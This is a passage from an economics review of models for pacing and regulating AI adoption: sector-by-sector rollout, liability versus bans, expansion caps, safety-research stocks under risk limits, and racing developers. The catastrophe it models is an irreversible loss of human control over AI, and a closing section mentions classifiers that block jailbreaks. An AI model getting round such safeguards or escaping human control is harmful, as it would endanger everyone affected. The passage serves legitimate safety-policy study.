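The left side is the extra output from switching now. Q_O and Q_N are the productivity of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the estimated chance that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what such a sector loses, which is the output of the old technology plus any damage (δ) beyond what the new technology produces. The planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and the technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N.

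Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could do. The planner starts with those that could do the least and adds others as the estimated risk falls. Adoption also tends to accelerate, because each time the estimated risk halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much net damage if a disaster happens. A fall from 8 to 4 per cent might raise the acceptable amount from 1 to 2 times a sector's output, and a further fall to 2 per cent would raise it to 4 times. If sectors are spread evenly over the range of possible damage, each halving adds twice as many sectors as the one before.

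Whether the best adoption path accelerates depends on how sectors differ. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman consider sectors that differ in how much they gain from the technology rather than in how much damage they could do. In that case, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time. The abstract of the 2024 published version accordingly describes the best path as "typically convex", meaning it usually accelerates.

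### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a discount rate of 4 per cent, an old technology that grows by 2 per cent a year, and a new one that grows by 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Possible damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The initial risk of 20 per cent is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model is also meant to cover lesser harms. The table shows the formula's results if no disaster happens.

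| Years without a disaster | Estimated chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors using it if it grows by 2.6% a year | Sectors using it if it grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate (43 by the formula) and almost 60 at the higher one. The faster-growing technology is first adopted after 9 years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But the rest of the economy should then adopt it more slowly.

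The reason is that damage grows with the technology's productivity. For a sector that can't switch back, net damage that starts at 1 million dollars a year has a present value of 71 million if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 million if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the technology's benefit when growth is fast, because more of the benefit lies far in the future. The first ten years account for 13 per cent of the discounted value of the new technology's output at the lower growth rate, but only 2 per cent at the higher one.

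These figures are sensitive to the discount rate. At 3.8 per cent, growth is only 0.2 points below it, which is why the present value of damage is so large. If the discount rate is 5 per cent instead of 4, the formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so faster progress no longer delays adoption. The model also doesn't work if growth exceeds the discount rate, because the present value of future output would then be infinite. It therefore can't be applied to the upper part of the forecast from which Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates.

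The result disappears if damage doesn't grow with productivity. In a version in the appendix with fixed damage, adoption is much faster, and faster progress speeds up adoption further. The same happens in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the suspected dangers of generative AI grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, where a better system can do more damage, but less so for harms that come from a system's mistakes.

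### What sector-specific rules add to a general tax

Firms switch too early if they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this if it equals the expected damage that each sector's firms would do to others. If no disaster happens and people learn about the risk faster than the technology grows, the tax eventually falls to zero.

A single tax for all sectors usually can't achieve the same result. Suppose a disaster would do 20 million dollars of damage a year in entertainment, of which firms would bear 15 million, and 40 million in political advertising, of which firms would bear 5 million. If the two sectors are otherwise alike, advertisers will switch first because a disaster would cost them less. A general tax delays both sectors but can't reverse their order, so any tax high enough to keep advertisers waiting also keeps entertainment firms waiting. A single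 tax works perfectly only if the sectors that could do the most damage would also bear the most themselves.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage can adopt AI freely while the others have to wait until a fixed date. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation when firms bear less than the full damage, and that combining it with a tax on all sectors is generally better than using either alone. The regulator has to know in which sectors AI could do the most damage, but doesn't have to calculate a separate tax for each. The EU's AI Act also treats sensitive uses differently, but it imposes duties on them instead of delaying them.

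### When harm appears only through use

Gans questions the assumption that waiting is enough to reveal harm. He compares two ways of learning. In "lab learning", researchers can discover harm before anyone uses the technology. In learning by doing, harm comes to light only through use, and wider use makes it more likely that somebody will notice. (This is learning about harm, whereas the learning by doing in the climate models lowers costs.)

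His model has two periods. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the second period counts 90 per cent as much as the first, a harmful technology does damage of 4, and the laboratory detects it half the time. The table shows how much of the economy should use the technology in the first period if the chance of harm is 20 or 27 per cent.

| How people learn about harm | Can they stop using the technology? | Best initial use, 20% chance of harm | Best initial use, 27% chance of harm |
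|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By using it | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using it | No | 69% | 45% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

At a 27 per cent chance of harm, the expected damage is 1.08, slightly more than the benefit of 1, so a planner who couldn't learn anything would never adopt the technology. If using the technology reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop using it, the planner should adopt it everywhere at once. Adoption loses 0.08 on average in the first period, but there is a 73 per cent chance that the technology is safe and brings a benefit worth 0.9 in the second. If a laboratory could provide the same information, the planner would wait for the results.

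When people can't stop using a technology once they adopt it, learning by doing can make a planner more or less cautious. A planner who would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere holds back, because full use would make any harm permanent, while one who would have rejected it tries it in part of the economy. Gans finds the same pattern in general, though in his model the second planner tries the technology only if the chance of harm isn't too high.

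The model assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period, which favours early use. If harm takes decades to appear, early use provides less information and leaves more people dependent on the technology.

Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for physical products and medicines, where results carry over to ordinary use, but less well when harm depends on how people react. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it.

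### The case for improving a harmful technology

Regulation also affects what researchers work on. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024, revised January 2025), Gans considers two competing technologies that may each turn out to be harmful. One of his examples is nuclear power, where heavy-water reactors were probably safer but light-water reactors took the lead after they were chosen for submarines. Path dependence then made switching costly.

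A government can prepare for the possibility that the leading technology proves harmful by funding research on an alternative, or by improving the leading technology until its benefits exceed the harm. Suppose technology A produces 10 and is known to do harm of 14, so nobody should use it. If research raises its output to 20, it yields a net gain of 6. Technology B doesn't work yet, but research could raise its output to 10, and it too may do harm of 14.

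If B has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, its expected net gain is 7.2, so the planner should put more scientists on B than on A. At 40 per cent, the expected gain is 4.4, and more than half the scientists should work on A, even though A is certainly harmful and B probably isn't. Gans calls this motive doubling down. The majority shifts from B to A at about 29 per cent.

The research in this example leaves A's harm at 14 but makes A useful enough to justify it. If harm grew in proportion to output, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the improved version of A would produce 20 and do harm of 28, and the reason to work on it would disappear. Even where the argument holds, the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit, and adding up gains and losses doesn't account for this.

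### Liability or restriction beforehand

Gans then compares four ways to regulate technology A once its harm is known. He assumes that the regulator can ban or tax only technologies proven harmful, so B is exempt until somebody proves it harmful.

- A ban on research performs worst. Scientists move to B, but firms can go on using the existing version of A, which does more harm than good.
- A ban on use sends the same scientists to B and also ends the harmful use of A. However, it rules out an improved version that would be worth having.
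- A tax equal to the harm stops firms from using A while it produces 10 but lets them use it if it reaches 20. Scientists therefore still have a reason to improve it.
- Liability, which makes firms pay for damage after it happens, does at least as well as the tax in every case. Firms that use B know they may have to pay too, so they take its possible harm into account before anyone has proved it.

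Liability's advantage over the tax depends on the rule that the regulator can't tax harm that is only suspected. Gans shows that, under a particular assumption about how research effort turns into success, a tax on expected harm would produce the best outcome. Liability is useful because firms can act on a suspicion when the government can't, or when the government knows less than they do.

Liability is also limited by what firms can pay. In Gans's model, a firm can't pay more than the technology produces. If B produces 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of causing harm of 14, the expected harm is 5.6 but the expected payment is only 4. The shortfall is modest, and liability still does much better than the tax, under which users of B pay nothing.

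The shortfall would be far larger for a catastrophe. Suppose a company with assets of 100 billion dollars takes a 1 per cent risk of doing 2 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 20 billion, but the company expects to pay only 1 billion, so liability gives it a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Gans accepts that prohibition becomes more attractive when harm would exceed the benefits of even an improved technology.

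Liability and bans also raise the commitment problem. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that a government would impose a tax after a disaster, because firms that can stop using the technology have already done so, and the rest can't. Courts might be less willing than legislatures to excuse firms. If scientists expect the regulator to lift a ban on using A once A becomes useful enough, they may continue the research that the ban was supposed to discourage. Gans avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator keeps its word.

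### A speed limit that responds to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. A firm decides how far to expand the technology in each period and can't reverse the expansion. The firm may know more about the danger than the regulator does. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears too little of the damage or keeps too much of the gain.

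They propose a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period. The regulator raises the cap as evidence comes in, setting it at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. For example, a company might be allowed to serve 1 million users in the first year. If no serious problem appears, the cap might rise to 10 million in the second year; otherwise it would stay at 1 million. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can expand as slowly as it likes.

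Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how much it likes risk. If the firm expands as fast as the cap allows, society gets what it would have got under direct control. If the firm expands more slowly, it must have a reason to fear the technology or to want the option of stopping. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, society would want to slow down too.

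Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later, provided that the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This solves part of the commitment problem, because a fixed date can become unreasonable when new evidence arrives, while the cap already changes with the evidence. It doesn't address lobbying, since the model assumes that the regulator always acts in society's interest.

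The guarantee doesn't cover a firm that is more cautious than society. Such a firm might expand too slowly because competitors would copy its success, and a cap can't make it expand faster. The theory also doesn't determine how high the cap should be for any real AI system. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that, along with monitoring and enforcement, to democratic debate.

### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

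| Model | Can users stop if harm appears? | Does learning about harm require use? | Do firms pay for the damage? | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Only in some sectors | No | In part | Adopt slowly, starting with the safest sectors |
| Gans on adoption | Both cases | Both cases | Not considered | Adopt quickly if use reveals harm and users can stop |
| Gans on research | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to what the technology produces | Prefer liability to bans |
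| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No | Partly | Possibly too little | Cap the rate of expansion |

The case for slow adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology everywhere as soon as it was more productive, however likely a disaster was, because sectors that switch back suffer no damage in the model. A real catastrophe might do most of its damage before anyone could react, in which case withdrawing the technology afterwards would help little.

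Gans's case for fast adoption depends on both of his other assumptions, that harm appears only through use and that people can stop once it does. In the example, when the chance of harm is 27 per cent, the best initial level of use is 100 per cent if both assumptions hold, but falls to 45 per cent or to zero if either fails. His preference for liability also depends on firms being able to pay for most of the damage.

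AI systems differ in whether their release can be reversed, whether testing can reveal their harms beforehand, and whether the supplier could pay for those harms. An employer can stop using a program that ranks job applicants, its bias may show up only in real decisions, and the supplier can probably compensate the people it wronged. It is therefore reasonable to allow early use and hold the supplier liable. A company that publishes a model that helps people make weapons can't recall the copies, and it couldn't compensate the victims of a mass killing. Tests before release might also reveal the danger, so waiting for their results is more valuable. A single date for regulating all AI would suit at least one of these cases badly.

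### Where the cost of a safeguard comes in

These models are about how quickly people should use a technology, and they don't let the regulator buy a safeguard, which would change the results. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse. In the two-period example, a safeguard that reduced the damage from 4 to 3 would make full adoption worthwhile at a 27 per cent chance of harm, even if nobody could learn anything. Gans adds that when people learn about harm by using the technology and can stop using it, reducing the damage also makes learning less valuable. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that a speed limit can give safety research more time. But none of the models includes the price of a safeguard or shows how a mandate might lower it.

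The price of a safeguard can determine when a mandate should start. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a technology will do $10 million of damage at a firm this year and again next year, and the regulator will learn at the end of this year whether it is harmful. A safeguard would prevent all the damage. If the regulator waits, the expected damage this year is $3 million, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the firm will have to install the safeguard next year. If the safeguard costs $8 million, waiting costs $5.4 million on average, compared with $8 million for an immediate mandate. If it costs $4 million, waiting costs $4.2 million on average, compared with $4 million for an immediate mandate. With the same uncertainty about harm, the regulator should therefore wait in the first case and act now in the second.

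## AI safety research under a risk limit and a deadline: a calibrated model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds its model around research that makes AI safer, which none of the models in the previous section include. An AI developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and making them safer. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a limit and that development will never run more than a year late. Whether any regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

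The paper and its companion on competition between developers are preprints, posted before peer review. Gan used Anthropic's AI system Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the drafts, and then checked the output. The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements, so the results show what would follow if those judgments and Gan's further assumptions were right.

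### Four options for slowing development

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed a week later with proposals for domestic regulation, which it called tentative. Gan describes four options:

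- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research
- a lag of, for example, nine months on the models that developers use for AI research
- a limit on risk, for example 1 per cent per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk

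The risk limit prescribes a result, like an emission standard, while the other options prescribe what a developer does with its computers. To enforce the limit, somebody has to estimate the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The AI Futures Project's worked example also covers the period from when an AI can fully automate software engineering to when an AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent. A rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan lets development reach each level of capability up to 12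 months later than it would at full speed.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

In the model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that protects every later system. The hazard at any moment is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of operating the current model for a month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Going slower spreads the same steps over more months, so it doesn't reduce the total danger from k, and it increases the time spent with dangerous models. Delay helps mainly if safety researchers make use of it.

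At full speed the developer spends 50 per cent of its computing power on capability research, 5 per cent on safety and 45 per cent on customers. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no computing power of its own, because developers learn something from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share spent on safety:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

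If the developer spends everything on safety, the share rises twentyfold, but learning is only 2.74 times as fast.

Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that the AI Futures Project's 40 per cent chance of catastrophe results from a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual. Hazards add up over time, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. To lower the chance to 40 per cent, the year of research has to remove 64 per cent of all later hazard, or 8.3 per cent a month. Gan calls this a productivity of 1. The figure rests on a guess about the effect of one policy, so a different guess would change it.

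### Why the limit requires at least 17 months of research

Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. Gan's limit is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. The hazard is 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57).

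With all computing power on safety and a productivity of 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, 12 more than full-speed development takes, so the research can finish in time if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. At half the assumed productivity, the research would take 34 months, and no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

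A productivity of 0.57 means that a year of ordinary safety research removes about 45 per cent of all later hazard, instead of 64 per cent. A regulator who can't rule out a productivity below 0.57 can't guarantee that both the risk limit and the deadline will be met.

Halving the limit adds only the time needed to halve the hazard once more. With the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 per cent per company, the same calculation gives 19 months and a minimum productivity of 0.64. Lower productivity is more damaging than a stricter limit because it makes every halving take longer.

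Gan chose the limit of 0.0492 so that a developer that met it by slowing down would use all 12 available months. This choice is part of why the two promises are hard to reconcile. The calculation also favors the regulator, because it assumes that all computing power goes to safety for the whole period, leaving none for building the final model.

### Repeating the plan with one eighth of the computing power

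A feasible plan has to leave enough computing power for capability research, and this gets easier as computing power grows. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Suppose a developer has 100 units today and plans to use 50 of them for capability research. If it waits a year, it will have 400 units, and the same research will take one eighth of them instead of half. Under the original plan, the developer would have 800 units after 18 months and use 400 for capability research. If it starts a year later, it will have 3,200 units at that stage, and 400 will again be one eighth of the total.

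Capability research in the model depends on the computing power devoted to it and the quality of the developer's own models. Both are the same at each stage as in the original plan, so the late developer reaches every stage exactly a year late and has seven eighths of its computing power free for other purposes.

Gan applies this to a two-part plan. For 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then repeats the original 18 months of development with one eighth of its computing power and uses the rest for safety research. Under this plan, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At that level, safety research halves the hazard 2.8 times in the first year and another 4.0 times in the next 18 months. The plan requires this total of 6.8 halvings, rather than 5.8, because taking the last development steps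 at full speed is as dangerous as operating the final model, so the two together double the hazard.

Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor proved that none exists.

### Risk and lost services

The table compares three versions of the plan at a productivity of 1. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 75 per cent.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years | Customer services lost over two years |
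|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% on safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

The plan in the middle row breaks the risk limit because it needs a productivity of 1.08. The last row shows the cheapest plan of this kind that meets both the risk limit and the deadline when the regulator is sure that productivity is at least 1. If productivity could be as low as 0.69, only the first plan meets the risk limit. At that productivity, it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with nearly 90 per cent for full-speed development according to the model's equations.

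Better evidence about safety research can therefore reduce the share of services that customers lose over five years from 13 to 4.1 per cent. These figures look small because computing power keeps doubling, so most of the services come in the later years. Over the first two years, customers lose either half or all of their services, depending on the plan. The first plan leaves the developer without customers for 30 months, and the model does not cover who would pay for the research during that time.

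The risk limit alone still allows a high chance of catastrophe. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 per cent chance, slightly more than at full speed. Gan also simulated a developer that runs at full speed for 13 months until it reaches the limit, then slows down just enough to stay there. At a productivity of 1, this developer meets both the limit and the deadline, but the chance of catastrophe is still 64.5 per cent. The safety-first plan also meets both, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe.

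Gan therefore also compared the limit with rules that prescribe how developers use computing power. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the chance of catastrophe when it delays development by a year. At full speed, the chance is 75 per cent in both columns. A minus sign means the rule raises the risk.

| Rule | Productivity of 1 | Productivity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
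| Pause, with the freed computing power spent on safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 |
| Risk limit, with the developer slowing down only when it reaches the limit | 10.5 | −24.5 |

The rules that move computing power into safety research early do best. Minimum shares also fix the development dates in advance, however productive safety research turns out to be, so a regulator can guarantee the deadline but not the level of risk. If safety research achieved nothing, these shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models.

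In the filter example, a limit on emissions rewarded more inventions than a rule requiring the filter. Here the prescriptive rule does better because safety knowledge takes time to build, and a developer can obey the limit for a year without building much of it. But the prescriptive rule is harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research.

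### Doing the research early or late

An extra month of safety research lowers all the hazard still to come, but people spend that month exposed to the current model. The net saving is

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of waiting. The table applies this formula to a short pause during full-speed development, with the usual safety research.

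| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of research | Added by waiting | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A month's pause helps more if it comes early, when the models are still fairly harmless and almost all the danger lies ahead. The benefit falls to zero by month 15.9, and later pauses make things worse unless the developer uses them to do more safety research than usual.

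Safety research may become more productive as models improve, since researchers can study stronger systems and use them as assistants. Methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research budget to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Fall, starting in the best month |
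|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting is noticeably better than starting at once only in the last row, where later research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even there, starting at once achieves over nine tenths of the benefit. A regulator who is unsure which row applies therefore loses little by starting early. The comparison holds the length of the pause fixed and ignores what customers lose from it, so it doesn't show that an early pause is worthwhile.

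The risk limit can change when a pause should start. Under the assumptions in the last row, no 12-month pause keeps the hazard under 0.0492. If the limit is 0.15, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard under it. An earlier pause leaves the final models too dangerous, and a later one starts after the developer has broken the limit. The best permitted pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for a pause in month 9.2, so in this case the monthly limit makes people slightly less safe overall.

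Goulder and Mathai's planner also starts research early but postpones most of the abatement. Gan's developer can't separate research from abatement in the same way. The harm comes from building and operating the models, so the developer can postpone only the models.

### What competition changes

So far the developer has done what the regulator asked. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three developers that choose their own speed. Each competes for a commercial prize, and a year's head start over a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three businesses.

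A developer that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing down together, and it may lose the prize. Gan calculates how much hazard a month of delay by everyone would have to remove before a developer would choose to slow down. If the three agreed on a common speed, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025, which makes up for earning their profits later. A competing developer needs a reduction of 0.083. Of this, 0.0075 makes up for the later profits, three times as much as before because the developer's own delay removes only a third of the hazard. The other 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

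| | Capability research (% of computing power) | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing developers | 50 | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33 | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months are an input, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose the AI Futures Project's full speed. The model does produce the 69 months, but that result is fragile. A research share of 0.06 per cent is almost a complete halt, and development finishes only because computing power has grown about 2,900-fold by then. It is hard to believe that investors would keep paying for this growth while developers hardly used it for research. The common rule also maximises developers' profits and ignores their customers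 and anyone else a catastrophe would harm, so 69 months isn't an estimate of what is best for society.

A mandate for safety research is less effective when developers compete. If the law requires each developer to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 per cent.

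Part of the reason is that the developers respond to the mandate by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. If they had kept it at 50 per cent, the model's equations would still put the chance of catastrophe at about 46 per cent. The increase therefore cancels only roughly a quarter of the mandate's benefit, and most of the remaining danger comes from the speed at which the developers were already going. Even a quarter may be too high, because developers in this model earn no money from customers and so lose nothing by taking away all the computing power that serves them.

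Voluntary restraint by one developer achieves little. If one developer adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord could therefore lower risk by improving safety work, but it would not slow the race.

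Publishing all capability research immediately would work much better in theory. No developer could get ahead, and each would take into account the whole hazard its research added, so all would slow down to the speed of the common rule. But this would require them to publish everything without delay, and foreign rivals could read it too.

Competition has the opposite effect in Puller's model of pollution standards, because a firm can gain from a standard that hurts its rival. In Gan's contest, developers win business only through speed. A safety standard that kept unsafe models off the market could give them a similar reason to compete on safety, but Gan's model doesn't include such a standard.

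### The number of developers and their resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety.

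Gan gives each additional developer its own computing power instead of dividing up a fixed total. When the number of developers rises from two to four, the share of computing power used for capability research rises from 11 to 95 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 81 per cent. These figures assume that the industry's hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard, individual developers may do less capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because two quite different assumptions about resources lead to it, though both models are theoretical.

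The two models differ more on restraint. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that in its researchers' model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can benefit all of them. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, if one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each business is worth without it, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals.

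Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain if somebody achieves AGI. When there are more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt them anyway. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it.

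The effect of limiting computing power also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also lower the risk when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but they raise it when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few developers. The authors see more promise in limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, or in a public project that puts safety first. Gan's model can't be used to test whether more resources lower the risk in this way, because it fixes the share that developers spend on safety.

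### How the results change with the inputs

The next table shows how the minimum productivity changes when Gan changes the assumptions. The last column is for the plan that starts with a year of safety research and then puts all spare computing power into safety.

| Assumption | Minimum productivity for any plan | Minimum for the safety-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.57 | 0.69 |
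| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of safety knowledge stops working | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Full-speed chance of catastrophe is 25, 10 or 5%, with the limit tightened to match | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The safety-first plan depends heavily on early knowledge staying useful. If half of that knowledge is no longer useful by the end, the plan fails at a productivity of 1. A longer development period makes both promises easier to keep but raises customers' five-year loss from 13 to 43 per cent, because they receive nothing for 48 of the 60 months.

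The apparently reassuring result in the last row follows from how Gan sets the limit. When the full-speed chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 25 per cent, the limit falls from 0.0492 to 0.0102 a month, so safety research still has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If the regulator kept the original limit, the model would require only about 10.5 months of research and a productivity of 0.35. Many people would consider 75 per cent far too high. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent.

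Lower risk also makes competition less damaging. When the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 in the higher-risk case. The contest for the prize also explains less of the danger. Removing the contest before making developers count the whole hazard closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 per cent in the higher-risk case. If developers are made to count the whole hazard first, removing the contest closes 20 per cent of the gap, compared with 39 per cent.

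The competition model cannot fit some inputs. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, developers do more than 50 per cent capability research even without a contest, because they want their profits sooner. If full-speed development takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50 per cent their best choice. With the original contest, they then put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, everything except the 5 per cent for safety. They do the same if safety research is only three quarters as productive as Gan assumes, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89 per cent.

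## Regulating AI before or after safety techniques become cheap

Gan's model treats safety knowledge as a single stock. But real safety techniques relate to AI systems in different ways, and the economic models imply different timing for regulation in each case.

### Replacements, additions and shared improvements

Some safer methods would replace a risky one. For example, an AI system whose reasoning engineers can check could replace one whose reasoning they can't. The two would compete for the same customers, as wind farms compete with coal plants, so Acemoglu and colleagues' argument against delay applies. If the two were strong substitutes, a temporary research subsidy could be enough.

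Other techniques are additions to an existing system, such as a program that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers. Like a chimney filter, this program doesn't lose customers when the main product improves, so the case against delay is weaker. A regulator can announce a permanent mandate now and have it take effect later, if little harm happens in the meantime.

Some research makes AI both safer and more capable. Training a model to do what users intend makes it safer and easier to sell, so companies pay for this work without a mandate. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that competition to build better coding assistants may make AI easier to control as a by-product. They also cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. If so, safety will get cheaper without regulation, and delaying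 regulation makes sense as long as the danger doesn't grow faster than safety gets cheaper. But companies will probably provide only as much safety as their customers will pay for.

The strongest argument for early redirection therefore applies only to safer technologies that would replace their rivals, because only a replacement falls further behind as its rival improves. The AI safety techniques with the best cost data are training methods and additions to existing systems, not replacements. Even a safer kind of AI that could replace its rival would probably use the same chips and much of the same data, and such knowledge spillovers make the gap between the two grow more slowly.

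### How misuse classifiers got cheaper

Anthropic has published the cost of one safety technique, its classifiers, at two dates a year apart. The classifiers are AI models that check requests and answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's own refusals.

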